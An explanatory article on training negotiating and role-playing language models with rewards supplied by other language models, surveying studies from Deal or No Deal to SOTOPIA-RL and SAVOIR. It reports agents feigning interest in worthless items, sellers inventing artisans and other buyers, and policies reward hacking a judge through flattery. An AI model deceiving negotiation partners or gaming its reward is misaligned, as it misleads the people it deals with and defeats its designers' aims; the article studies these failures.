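# Language models as the source of reward in negotiation and other social tasks

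## What does it mean for a language model to supply the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error: the program acts, receives a number called the reward that rates the result, and changes to earn higher rewards. Developers use this method to improve language models, the programs behind chatbots. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often supply the reward by comparing the answer with the right one or running the code. Negotiation, persuasion and cooperation seldom allow such a check. Since 2023, researchers have experimented with having one language model hold the conversation and another read it and supply the reward.

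### A bargaining episode

A small game from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) shows how the parts fit together. The team collected 5,808 typed negotiations between pairs of online workers, then trained models on the same task. Two players chat to divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 over the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the two cannot both reach 10. When one player declares a deal, each separately records who gets what, and both score zero if the records conflict. After ten turns the players may also give up without a deal, in which case both also score zero.

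Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values each hat at 3 points, and the book and each ball at 1. Ben values the book at 4, each ball at 2 and each hat at 0. Ann asks for the hats and the book, and Ben agrees, so Ann gets 7 points and Ben gets 6 from the three balls.

A model in training, called the policy, now plays Ann's side, and a second language model, called the partner model, plays Ben's. Given the conversation so far and its private values, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next message. Each message it sends is an action. The whole conversation, from first offer to deal or breakdown, is an episode, and the 7 points are the reward. After the episode, the training algorithm makes the policy's messages more likely if the reward was higher than usual and less likely if it was lower. Lewis and colleagues compared each reward with a running average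 of earlier rewards. They held the partner model fixed because the language drifted away from human English when both models learned at once.

Training of this kind produced a tougher negotiator. When the trained policy negotiated with a model that only imitated people, it averaged 7.1 points and the imitator averaged 4.2. Some agents pretended to want an item worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" it, a tactic nobody had designed. But the policy had learned to beat the partner it practised on, and the gain was much less clear with human partners. It reached agreement with them in 67.3% of dialogues, compared with 76.5% for the imitator, and its average score over all dialogues was slightly lower than the imitator's.

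### Why points are not enough

The reward in this game is verifiable, which means a fixed rule computes it from the outcome. But the rule uses only the division of the items. If Ann had taken a ball instead of the book, she would still have had 7 points, and Ben would have had 8. The policy gets the same reward for either deal, and for 7 points won by feigning interest. That may be acceptable between strangers who never meet again, but when colleagues have to go on sharing an office, a deal that scores well can do lasting damage to their relationship.

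*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points to another difficulty, which is that the result of a negotiation is an unreliable guide to the quality of each message. A misleading claim can help secure a good price, and a friendly question may build trust without changing the price. In mathematics, the final result is a better guide to the quality of each step, because a correct answer usually requires correct steps.

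Some aims also can't be written as a formula. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) imagine two people who each send an agent to negotiate their pay. One is a working mother who needs a livable wage and wants the agent to be stubborn. The other is a new hire who cares more about getting on with the company and wants the agent to be "versatile". Nobody has an equation for versatility, but people can recognise it, which is why the field turned to ratings.

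### From human ratings to model ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the earlier way to train a language model toward goals that are hard to specify. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between its answers and train a reward model, usually another language model with its last layer replaced, to output scores that predict those preferences. Finally, they train the original model with reinforcement learning, using those scores as the reward.

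People compare answers here because comparing two is much easier than writing an ideal one. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey with the same title, set out in detail, assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

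Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a reward model in the same way, but a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain language, showed a model pairs of answers to harmful requests, and asked it which answer fitted a given principle better. They then used its choices in place of human preferences about harm to train the reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Asking an off-the-shelf language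 model for a score during training, without a separate reward model, worked even better. None of those tasks was a negotiation, so the results are a reason to try AI feedback on social tasks but don't prove that it works there.

Much of the appeal of using a language model is its low cost. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. That bias is a problem for reinforcement learning because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of episodes, but a policy can learn to write long, polite messages if the model consistently prefers them.

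Papers in this area often describe their training as free of human labels or annotations, meaning that people don't rate the individual episodes. A good deal of human judgment remains, and most of it enters before training starts. People write the rubric (the list of criteria that the judge scores one by one) and the prompt that explains it. The judge is usually a commercial chat model that human preferences have already shaped.

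*Constitutional AI* used written principles as the only human oversight for harmlessness, though its summary presents them as the only human oversight overall. The reward model also learned from human labels of helpfulness, the process began with a model already trained with RLHF, and Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

### Three jobs for the model

In the simplest case, a language model scores the finished conversation. A model used this way is called a language-model judge. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 reads each completed role-play and scores every participant on seven criteria, and the combined score becomes that participant's reward at the end of the episode.

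A single score for a twenty-turn conversation doesn't show which turns earned it. Working that out is called credit assignment, and a language model can do it too. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the full transcript and had it estimate how much each message contributed to the result, so that the policy received a reward for each one.

A language model can also play the person whose agreement is the reward, such as a customer who may buy or a voter who may change sides. No one grades the conversation separately. Where a judge might misread what a conversation was worth, the risk here is that the simulated customer accepts a pitch that wouldn't persuade a real one. Deal or No Deal has the same risk to a lesser degree, because a fixed rule counts the points but the partner model decides whether there is a deal. This is one possible explanation for why the trained policy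 did better against its practice partner than against people.

### SOTOPIA

Much of the research on judged conversations uses SOTOPIA, a role-play environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to test the social abilities of language models. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with a personality, an occupation and a secret. GPT-4 generated the scenarios and characters, and the researchers checked the scenarios by hand and discarded a tenth of them.

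In one scenario, a man is asking 100 dollars for an antique chair on his patio. The buyer wants to get it for 80, the seller wants to get 90, and neither can see the other's goal. How much the characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends see everything except secrets, and strangers see nothing. On each turn a player speaks, makes a gesture, takes a physical action, does nothing or leaves. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, and the judge then scores each player on seven dimensions.

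| Dimension | Range | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the player achieved the private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and fitted the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the player gained new and important information |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the player kept private information private |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the exchange preserved or improved the relationship, and its effect on the player's reputation |
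| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the player respected social norms and the law |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Short-term gains such as earnings, and long-term ones such as job security |

An agent can only lose points on secrets and social rules, because the designers treat discretion and lawful conduct as the minimum. The ranges matter when the scores are added without weights, since four extra points for knowledge then offset four lost on the goal. A buyer who asks many good questions about the chair but overpays for it can score as well as one who asks fewer questions and gets a better price.

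Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge after finding that its scores followed those of human raters closely on goal completion but only weakly on secrets. They also had GPT-4 play characters in the 20 scenarios it found hardest, called SOTOPIA-hard. In these scenarios, GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and habitually restated what the other side had said before answering. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback caused this habit. If so, a judge with the same training might favour responses written this way.

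SOTOPIA began as a test, and researchers have since used its scores as rewards. It is still in use. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports results on its full and hard sets, and one of the methods it compares is a policy trained with the GRPO algorithm on the goal-completion score alone.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Training then makes the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

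A score of 9 therefore counts in a response's favour when the group averages 7, and against it when the group averages 9.5. A judge that scores every response two points too high does no harm under this scheme, because the average rises by the same amount, but one that scores only flattering responses two points too high rewards flattery.

### When the score and the aim come apart

The judge's score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. In the chair scenario, suppose the designers want a seller whom buyers would gladly deal with again, and the judge gives a higher relationship score to messages that contain thanks and compliments. Early in training, the policy stops being curt, so the score rises and buyers are happier. Later, it opens every message by praising the buyer's taste, and the score keeps rising while actual buyers start to find the seller insincere.

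By then the policy is reward hacking, which means it raises the proxy reward by exploiting the judge's errors, without improving the behaviour the score was meant to measure. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward goes with better behaviour. Lambert describes the true objective as improving and then getting worse. He separates this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. The flattering seller would flatter just as fluently in a new scenario, so it has learned a general skill, though not the intended one.

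A policy can learn to exploit a judge's errors even when the judge is accurate on average. The proxy reward can be treated as the true value of a conversation plus the judge's error. Training favours conversations in which this sum is high, whether because they are good or because the judge overrates them. As Liu and colleagues explain, the policy also changes as it learns, and starts producing text that was rare or absent when anyone last checked the scores against human opinion. Training often includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of its starting version. This slows the drift but does not correct the judge's errors.

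Over-optimised models are known to give wordy, overconfident answers, repeat themselves, apologise needlessly and tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have seen these symptoms mainly in chat assistants and single pieces of writing, so they are only a rough guide to how a negotiating agent will behave. A negotiating agent also influences what its partner says, which makes up the other half of the transcript that the judge reads.

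## Can a prompted model reward the negotiating style a user asks for?

Kwon and colleagues asked whether a user could describe a quality such as stubbornness or versatility in a short prompt and leave the scoring to a language model. Their experiments, published in early 2023, started this line of work. As the judge, they used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from before ChatGPT, with no further training on anyone's preferences.

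### From a prompt to a reward

The user writes the objective only once, before training starts. After each episode, a program assembles a prompt for GPT-3 from a description of the task, the user's objective, a record of the episode, and a question asking whether the agent met the objective. Another program looks for "Yes" or "No" in GPT-3's answer and converts that word to a reward of 1 or 0. In the rare cases where neither word appears, training skips the episode.

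The prompt for a stubborn negotiator in Deal or No Deal opens with one sentence about Alice and Bob splitting books, hats and balls, followed by three past negotiations. In the first, Alice asks for one book, the hat and all four balls. Bob makes a counter-offer, Alice repeats her demand, and Bob gives in, so she wins by 9 points to 0. The question "Is Alice a stubborn negotiator?" follows, and the answer given is yes, because she repeatedly suggested the same proposal. The answer for the other two negotiations is no, because Alice doesn't repeat herself.

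The prompt then describes the new episode, in which Bob asks for all three balls and Alice agrees at once, leaving her with 1 point to his 9. It ends with the same question, but no answer. GPT-3 should reply "No", which gives Alice a reward of 0.

The policy that plays Alice is a small neural network, far simpler than GPT-3. It learned first by imitating human negotiators and then through reinforcement learning against a fixed Bob. On each turn it picks one of five moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree or end) instead of writing sentences, and a proposal is a count of items. The judge therefore reads a log of moves, without flattery, threats or small talk.

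For most of the tests, Kwon and colleagues wrote an exact definition of each objective and reserved it for evaluation. Labelling accuracy measures how often GPT-3's rewards during training agreed with that definition. Agent accuracy measures how often the trained agent's behaviour satisfied it. The table gives averages over all the objectives in each test. The last column is for agents trained with rewards taken directly from the definition.

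| Test | Labels, baseline | Labels, GPT-3 | Agents, baseline | Agents, GPT-3 | Agents, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the Ultimatum Game and Deal or No Deal, the baseline is a small network trained to predict labels from the same examples GPT-3 was given. In the matrix games, the baseline is GPT-3 with a prompt that doesn't mention the objective.

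### The Ultimatum Game

One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers they find unfair, and they disagree about what counts as unfair. The researchers trained agents to respond on behalf of five imagined users. Two reject offers below a set share of the money, 30% for one and 60% for the other. Two reject unfair offers below a set amount, $10 for one and $100 for the other. The fifth rejects everything except an even split.

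When the prompt held ten labelled examples without explanations, GPT-3 and the baseline did about equally well. With only one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the baseline got worse. Removing the explanation from the one-example prompt lowered GPT-3's labelling accuracy by about 32 points and the accuracy of the resulting agents by about 29.

The prompt's wording explains this result. In the example for the 30% user, the responder is offered 22 cents from a 10-dollar pot. The prompt includes an explanation that the responder should reject the offer because it is less than 3 dollars, which is exactly the user's threshold. GPT-3 was therefore given the rule, while the baseline, which accepts only numbers as input, was not. This makes the result weak evidence that a language model can infer a preference from one example, but better evidence that a user can get usable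 rewards by stating a preference in a sentence, which no ordinary classifier allows.

### Matrix games

In these games, two players each choose between two actions, which makes four possible outcomes. The team used the classic games Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes. In their version of Chicken, each player scores 2 in one outcome, one player scores 3 and the other 1 in two outcomes, and both score 0 in the fourth.

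Here the user named a well-known objective but gave no examples. An outcome maximizes total welfare if it has the largest sum of payoffs, and it satisfies equality if both players receive the same payoff. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, means making the worse-off player's payoff as large as possible. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if neither player can gain without the other losing. GPT-3 was prompted to define the objective, reason step by step and list every qualifying outcome.

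The agents were much more accurate than their labels, 0.88 against 0.61, because an agent needs only one good outcome to aim for, while a judge has to list them all. In Chicken, for example, three of the four outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so a judge that lists only one has given an incomplete answer. Agents reached 100% accuracy on total welfare and equality, and 75% on the other two objectives. The scoring was also lenient in a way that matters for real users, since an agent would count as fully accurate on equality even if it steered both players to the outcome where they get nothing.

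GPT-3's labelling accuracy depended partly on the familiar layout of the games. When the researchers shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, its lead over the baseline shrank from 48 points to 36, even though the shuffled games are no harder to solve. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the standard versions were in GPT-3's training data. The agents' score of 0.88 comes from the standard layout. Sensitivity to order is also a general problem with language-model judges. GPT-3 correctly defined every objective except Rawlsian fairness, which it got partly right, so most of its mistakes came from applying the definitions.

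Newer evidence fits the suspicion about memory. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that does well on famous games. On unnamed two-by-two games with random payoffs, the best of its four attempts came close to the solution only 34% of the time, and adding three solved examples to the prompt cut this to 10%. The model had to calculate the best mix of actions for each player in a purely competitive game, which is harder than labelling, so a judge that only has to add up payoffs may do better.

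Stating the objective at all also matters. Without one, GPT-3's choices were close to random. Current models have stronger leanings, but these vary a great deal from model to model. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed 15 models in high-stakes stories built on games of this kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that was best for the two sides together 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2% of the time. These models were playing a side rather than labelling outcomes, but a vague prompt could still easily produce one reward from one judge and nearly the opposite from another.

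### Four styles in Deal or No Deal

The negotiation test comes closest to the salary example. For each of four styles, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 three labelled negotiations and trained a separate Alice. The right-hand columns show how the trained agents behaved.

| Style | Definition used for marking | Alice's average lead over Bob, in points | Share of Alice's messages that were distinct | Negotiations ending in a deal |
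|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Makes the same proposal repeatedly | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

The styles differ clearly in sample negotiations over one set of items, where a hat is worth 7 points to each player. The competitive Alice insists on the hat and all three balls and wins by 10 points to 3. The push-over Alice lets Bob have the hat and loses by the same score. The stubborn Alice asks for the hat and one ball four times in a row, Bob keeps asking for the hat, and both end up with nothing.

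That last outcome earns the full reward for stubbornness. The reward in this set-up depends only on the label, so training doesn't encourage the agent to earn points unless the style requires them. An agent that fails to reach a deal in 18% of negotiations may not serve the working mother in the salary example well. She would need an agent trained with a reward for the money it negotiates as well as its style.

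Averaged over the styles, the agents trained on the judge's labels came within 4 points of those trained on the true reward. In the competitive style, training on the true reward led to more breakdowns, which count as failures because neither side comes out ahead. Kwon and colleagues note that an agent trained on a judge's labels can beat one trained on the true reward because of reward hacking or chance in training.

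The results for the versatile style show that labelling accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reward model. The baseline labelled this style as accurately as GPT-3, but agents trained on its labels did much worse than agents trained on GPT-3's. About 70% of the training episodes were not versatile, and the baseline had learned to answer "no" 96% of the time. Those answers matched the definition of versatile most of the time, but they were nearly useless for training because the policy's occasional successes also earned 0, leaving it no reward to learn from.

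A similar gap appeared when the team replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor. Labelling accuracy fell by an average of 15 points, while agent accuracy fell by 49. In the matrix games, by contrast, mediocre labels had still produced good agents. An agent's performance depends on which episodes the judge gets wrong, and average labelling accuracy doesn't measure that.

The small network would have needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to catch up with GPT-3. That makes it impractical for a user who wants a personal negotiating agent, whereas GPT-3 needed only three examples.

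### Ten users and their own styles

All the results so far depend on definitions that the researchers wrote. In a pilot study, they asked ten people to choose a style, either one of the four or one of their own, without showing them the team's definitions. Four people chose gentle styles such as polite or considerate, four chose tougher ones such as stubborn or ambitious, and two chose versatile. Each person looked through ten sample negotiations, picked three, said whether Alice had shown the chosen style in each, and explained why.

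The team trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with every yes and no swapped. Both agents then took part in ten test negotiations, and the users rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent matched the style they had in mind. The agent trained on the real answers averaged 3.72 and the other averaged 1.56, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

This is the most persuasive part of the paper, because users judged the agents by their own standards, for which no formula existed. But the comparison was with an agent trained to do the opposite of what the user wanted, which is easy to beat. The study didn't include an agent trained only on points or one trained on the baseline's labels, so we can't tell how much the language model added. The score of 3.72 also leaves room for improvement.

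### How much did the judge work out for itself?

The explanations in the example prompts come very close to defining each style, although Kwon and colleagues stress that they gave GPT-3 only examples and no definitions. The hidden rule for a stubborn Alice is that she repeatedly suggests the same proposal, and the example prompt uses almost exactly those words to explain its one "yes". A few lines of code could apply the rule to a log of offers. Kwon and colleagues deliberately kept it simple because they needed a definition to mark GPT-3's answers against, but as a result the test mostly measured whether GPT-3 could apply a rule it had just read.

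The paper's variations on the stubborn prompt support this reading. The original scored 0.97. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms, including the obscure "froward", lowered the average to 0.91, and using different negotiations as examples lowered it to 0.93. Changing the explanations, in some cases to poor ones or none, lowered it to 0.79. All of these scores are still higher than the small network's 0.58. The word and the examples evidently helped GPT-3 somewhat, and the explanation helped more.

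The paper also does not fully support the claim that language models remove the need for human labels. The matrix games used no labelled examples, but the Ultimatum Game used one or ten, and Deal or No Deal used three for each style. The method greatly reduces the labelling needed, but the user still has to judge some behaviour and explain the judgment well.

Another limitation is that the reward is only yes or no. A negotiator who repeats an offer once gets the same reward as one who repeats it ten times, and if every early attempt at a difficult style gets a "no", the rewards don't indicate which came closest. The team suggested making a finer scale from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and later judges for social tasks mostly give graded scores.

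Blair, Larson and Law (2025) came closest to a replication in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They adapted the method, using GPT-3.5, and tried it on the values of 30 ordinary people, whose rules had many parts. Twenty-one of them judged whether an agent was "respectful" as it gathered apples in a small grid world with four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. The other nine decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

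The labels were much less accurate than in the original tests. The adapted method scored 59% on respect, using a measure that weights yes and no cases equally, so that always answering "no" scores 50%. It scored 53% on the car dilemmas. Participants meant very different things by respect. One checked only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each weighed seven features. Only one pair of participants relied on the same set of features.

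Blair and colleagues got better results by having the model talk with the user first. It guessed which features the person was relying on, suggested others, and asked for a response. Accuracy rose to 68% on respect and 65% on the dilemmas. Some participants changed their definitions during the conversation, which suggests that part of the difficulty is that some users haven't yet decided what they want. A small network trained on 30 of a person's own labels was less accurate on respect (59%) but more accurate on the dilemmas (79%). These results are only loosely comparable with GPT-3's 0.90, because the tasks and the choice of examples differed, and the team measured only label accuracy and didn't train any agents.

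More recent models are probably better judges of negotiation records. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic and social reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled messages from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the question. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) asked smaller models which of eight tactics each message used, and compared the answers with those of three experts. The models recognised apologies and compliments easily but had trouble with expressions of personal opinion. Agreement was poor when the prompt only asked the question, better when it defined the tactics, and best when it also gave examples, so the quality of the user's instructions still matters, as it did for GPT-3. Neither team used the labels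 as rewards, so it is unknown whether they would stay accurate once a policy was trained against them.

### Written advice in place of a number

A reward of 0 shows that an episode failed but not what to change. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had a language model give advice instead. Two models haggle over a balloon. The seller always opens at 20 dollars and the buyer at 10, so a sensible deal falls in between. When they finish, another copy of one player's model acts as a critic, reading the conversation and writing three suggestions for that player. The player keeps the advice and the earlier conversation in its prompt for the next round, while its opponent starts afresh.

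In one example, the seller sold a balloon for 16 dollars in the first round. The critic recommended stressing how special the balloon was, building rapport, and mentioning other interested buyers. In the next round, the seller described the balloon as a one-of-a-kind piece made by expert artisans and sold it for 17 dollars.

Over 500 games for each model, a model's advice raised sellers' average prices by $0.77 for GPT-3.5, $1.24 for Claude Instant and $1.58 for Claude 1.3, compared with $0.57, $1.59 and $1.49 for human advice. The human advice was three tips drawn at random from ten the researchers had written beforehand, so it wasn't tailored to the conversation. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates what people could do. The result shows that a model's advice can match generic human tips, but not that it can match a human coach.

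Buyers were harder to help. With advice, the two weaker models paid only 20 and 50 cents less for the balloon on average, while Claude 1.3 saved $1.20 and GPT-4 saved $3. Some models couldn't use advice at all. One from AI21 Labs repeated its earlier strategy, and one from Cohere turned down $10 for the balloon and then accepted $8.

The critic's advice never becomes a score, so the player gains nothing by pleasing the critic. The price, which a judge can't inflate, shows whether the advice worked. But price has the same limitations here as points have in Deal or No Deal. Over five rounds of advice, sellers who won higher prices also lost more deals, and the average price excludes failed negotiations. The price also doesn't reflect honesty. Sellers claimed that artisans had made the balloon, which nothing in the game established, and that other buyers were interested, when there were none.

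The messages also grew longer with each round, which didn't always help. Claude 1.3 wrote more than GPT-4 and got worse prices.

This kind of advice leaves the model itself unchanged. Fu and colleagues used it because they couldn't afford reinforcement learning on large models. They expected real training to bring similar gains but didn't test this. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) argues that methods like this can't take a negotiator beyond the strategic reasoning its base model already has. The results in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) are consistent with that, since a later form of feedback helped more capable models more. Some of the benefit may not need feedback. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), an ordinary prompted agent simply told to reason about its opponent often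 did as well as one that had received feedback, although agents given both did better still.

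## How does a score for a whole conversation become a reward for each utterance?

Training adjusts how likely a policy is to send each message, but the judge's score covers the whole conversation. The crudest solution to this credit assignment problem is to give every message the final score. This can work, because useful messages turn up more often in conversations that go well. But a pointless remark in a good conversation gets the same reward as the offer that closed the deal, and it takes many episodes for such errors to average out.

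### Dividing the score with hindsight

Yu and colleagues started from conversations in which GPT-4o played both characters. After each episode, a judge gave a player its SOTOPIA score for goal completion, G. GPT-4o then gave each of that player's utterances a share A, between 0 and 1, for its contribution. The reward for an utterance is the product of the two:

r = G × A

Suppose the seller of the antique chair says three things and scores G = 8. She explains that a craftsman restored the chair last year, offers it for 92 dollars with free delivery, and remarks on the weather after the buyer agrees. If the judge gives these utterances shares of 0.5, 1 and 0, their rewards are 4, 8 and 0. The shares don't have to add up to 1. If G were 2, the same shares would give rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so a good utterance in a failed negotiation still gets a small reward.

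The researchers repeated this procedure for the relationship and knowledge scores. Because the dimensions have different ranges, they subtracted the lowest reward in each dimension and divided by the difference between the highest and lowest. They then averaged the three results. If goal rewards run from 0 to 10, the seller's offer gets 0.8 for the goal. With 0.5 for relationship and 0.2 for knowledge, its final reward is 0.5. The lowest and highest values must come from many conversations. If they came from a single conversation, G would cancel out, and the best utterance in a failed negotiation would get the same reward as the best utterance in a successful one.

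GPT-4o needed the full transcript to assign the shares, but the transcript is incomplete while the policy is choosing what to say. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the finished labels from the conversation so far and the proposed utterance. The reward model and the policy both started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

The policy first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations (behaviour cloning) and was then trained with GRPO. Each GRPO group consists of possible replies at one point in a stored conversation, and the reward model scores each one. The conversation doesn't continue after the reply, so the policy learns about its consequences only through the reward model's prediction.

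The shares measure contribution rather than merit, so a judge that follows its instructions gives a large share to a lie that raises the price.

### Which parts of the method matter?

Yu and colleagues trained a separate policy with each of four rules for dividing the goal score. They tested the policies on SOTOPIA-hard, which in this line of work means 14 difficult scenarios, with the behaviour-cloned model as the partner and GPT-4o as the judge. The middle columns show what each rule would give the seller's three utterances.

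| Rule | Restoration | Offer | Weather | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every utterance gets G | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.61 |
| Singular: one utterance gets G, the rest get 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6.64 |
| Scaled: the shares must add up to 1 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0 | 6.74 |
| Direct: each share is set independently | 4 | 8 | 0 | 7.21 |

The behaviour-cloned policy scored 6.76 before any reinforcement learning. Only the direct rule improved on that score, and the uniform rule lowered it by more than a point. GRPO may be part of the reason. A reward model trained on uniform labels learns to predict how the whole conversation will end, so its scores for different replies to the same message are similar, and the small differences between them are largely noise. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which amplifies that noise into full-sized rewards and penalties. The scaled rule has another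 weakness, since it gives an utterance a smaller reward just because the conversation is long.

A policy rewarded only for goals scored 7.21 on goals, and adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised that score to 7.81. A policy rewarded only for relationships scored 7.24 on goals, about the same as the policy rewarded only for goals. Friendliness may get people to agree in these scenarios, but GPT-4o may also rate pleasant conversations higher on every dimension. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

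Doubling the weight of the goal in the three-part reward lowered the goal score to 7.05, below the score from rewarding the goal alone. Adding believability as a fourth part lowered it to 6.30. If results vary this much between training runs, a gap of 0.03 is not evidence of a real difference, and even the lead of the three-part reward is somewhat uncertain.

The trained policy scored 7.81 when GPT-4o labelled each utterance after seeing the full episode. When GPT-4o saw only the conversation up to that utterance, the policy scored 6.69, slightly below its starting point. Later turns can show why an utterance mattered. If the buyer can't collect the chair and free delivery settles the deal, an earlier question about whether he owns a van was useful, even though it looked like small talk at the time. Several weaker models produced labels that correlated with GPT-4o's at above 0.7, so the method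 doesn't seem to need one particular judge, though models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

Yu and colleagues also used their reward models without reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several replies from the behaviour-cloned policy. Choosing with the three-part reward model gave a score of 6.85, compared with 7.20 for the one trained on scaled goal labels. The three-part model was among the worst at choosing replies even though it was the best for training, and it isn't clear why.

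The trained agent also got worse at keeping secrets. On the full set of SOTOPIA scenarios, its average score for this fell from −0.09 to −0.61, and to −1.31 when the goal had double weight. Sharing private information can build rapport and draw out information in return, and the reward did not penalize it.

### Estimating what an utterance was worth

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to this method. First, the judge follows no principle when it divides the score among the utterances. Second, the credit depends on how one conversation ended, so a shrewd proposal gets little credit if the partner happened to reject it.

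They replace the judge's shares with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Imagine adding the utterances to the conversation one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each one raises the expected score when it joins. An utterance's Shapley value φ is its average contribution over all the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

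Here n is the number of utterances, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out utterance i. |S| is the number of utterances in the group, and v(S) is the expected score of a conversation that contains only those utterances.

In a simplified example with only two utterances, the seller's account of the restoration and her offer, the expected score is 5 with neither, 6 with the account alone, 7 with the offer alone and 9 with both. The account adds 1 point if it is added first and 2 if it is added after the offer, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. The offer adds 2 points if it is added first and 3 if it is added after the account, so its value is 2.5. The two values add up to 4, the full rise from 5 to 9. Together the utterances add 1 point more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the method splits that point equally between them.

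To estimate v(S), Feng and colleagues cut the utterances outside S, and the partner's replies to them, from the transcript. They then have two models continue the remaining conversation twice, and average the scores. An utterance therefore gets credit for the conversations it could lead to. The goal counts for 50% of each score, the relationship for 30% and knowledge for 20%.

Sixteen utterances form 65,536 possible groups, too many to simulate. The researchers sample at most 200, mostly very small or nearly complete groups, and estimate the Shapley values with a weighted regression. By their formula, a conversation with 16 utterances needs 194 groups and 388 simulations, although their own estimate gives about half as many. They then train a reward model to predict the results, so the simulations are run before reinforcement learning starts.

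The Shapley value is provably the only division that meets certain fairness conditions, but this guarantee covers only the division of v. The values of v still come from simulated partners and a model's scores. A transcript with missing utterances may also make little sense, for example if a character accepts an offer that nobody has made.

The final rescaling weakens the guarantee further. In the paper's worked example, Mia wants to finish a level of a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. Her four utterances have Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3. The most valuable is her offer to finish in five minutes and then write him an outline. The method rescales these values to run from 0 to 10, so Mia's offer gets 10 and her closing remark gets 0, even though the remark helped slightly. The best utterance of a failed conversation would also get 10.

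With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, SAVOIR scored 7.18 on SOTOPIA-hard, almost the same as the 7.17 that Yu and colleagues reported for their method, SOTOPIA-RL, with the same partner and judge. SAVOIR's lead is larger against Feng and colleagues' own rerun of SOTOPIA-RL on limited hardware, which scored 6.68.

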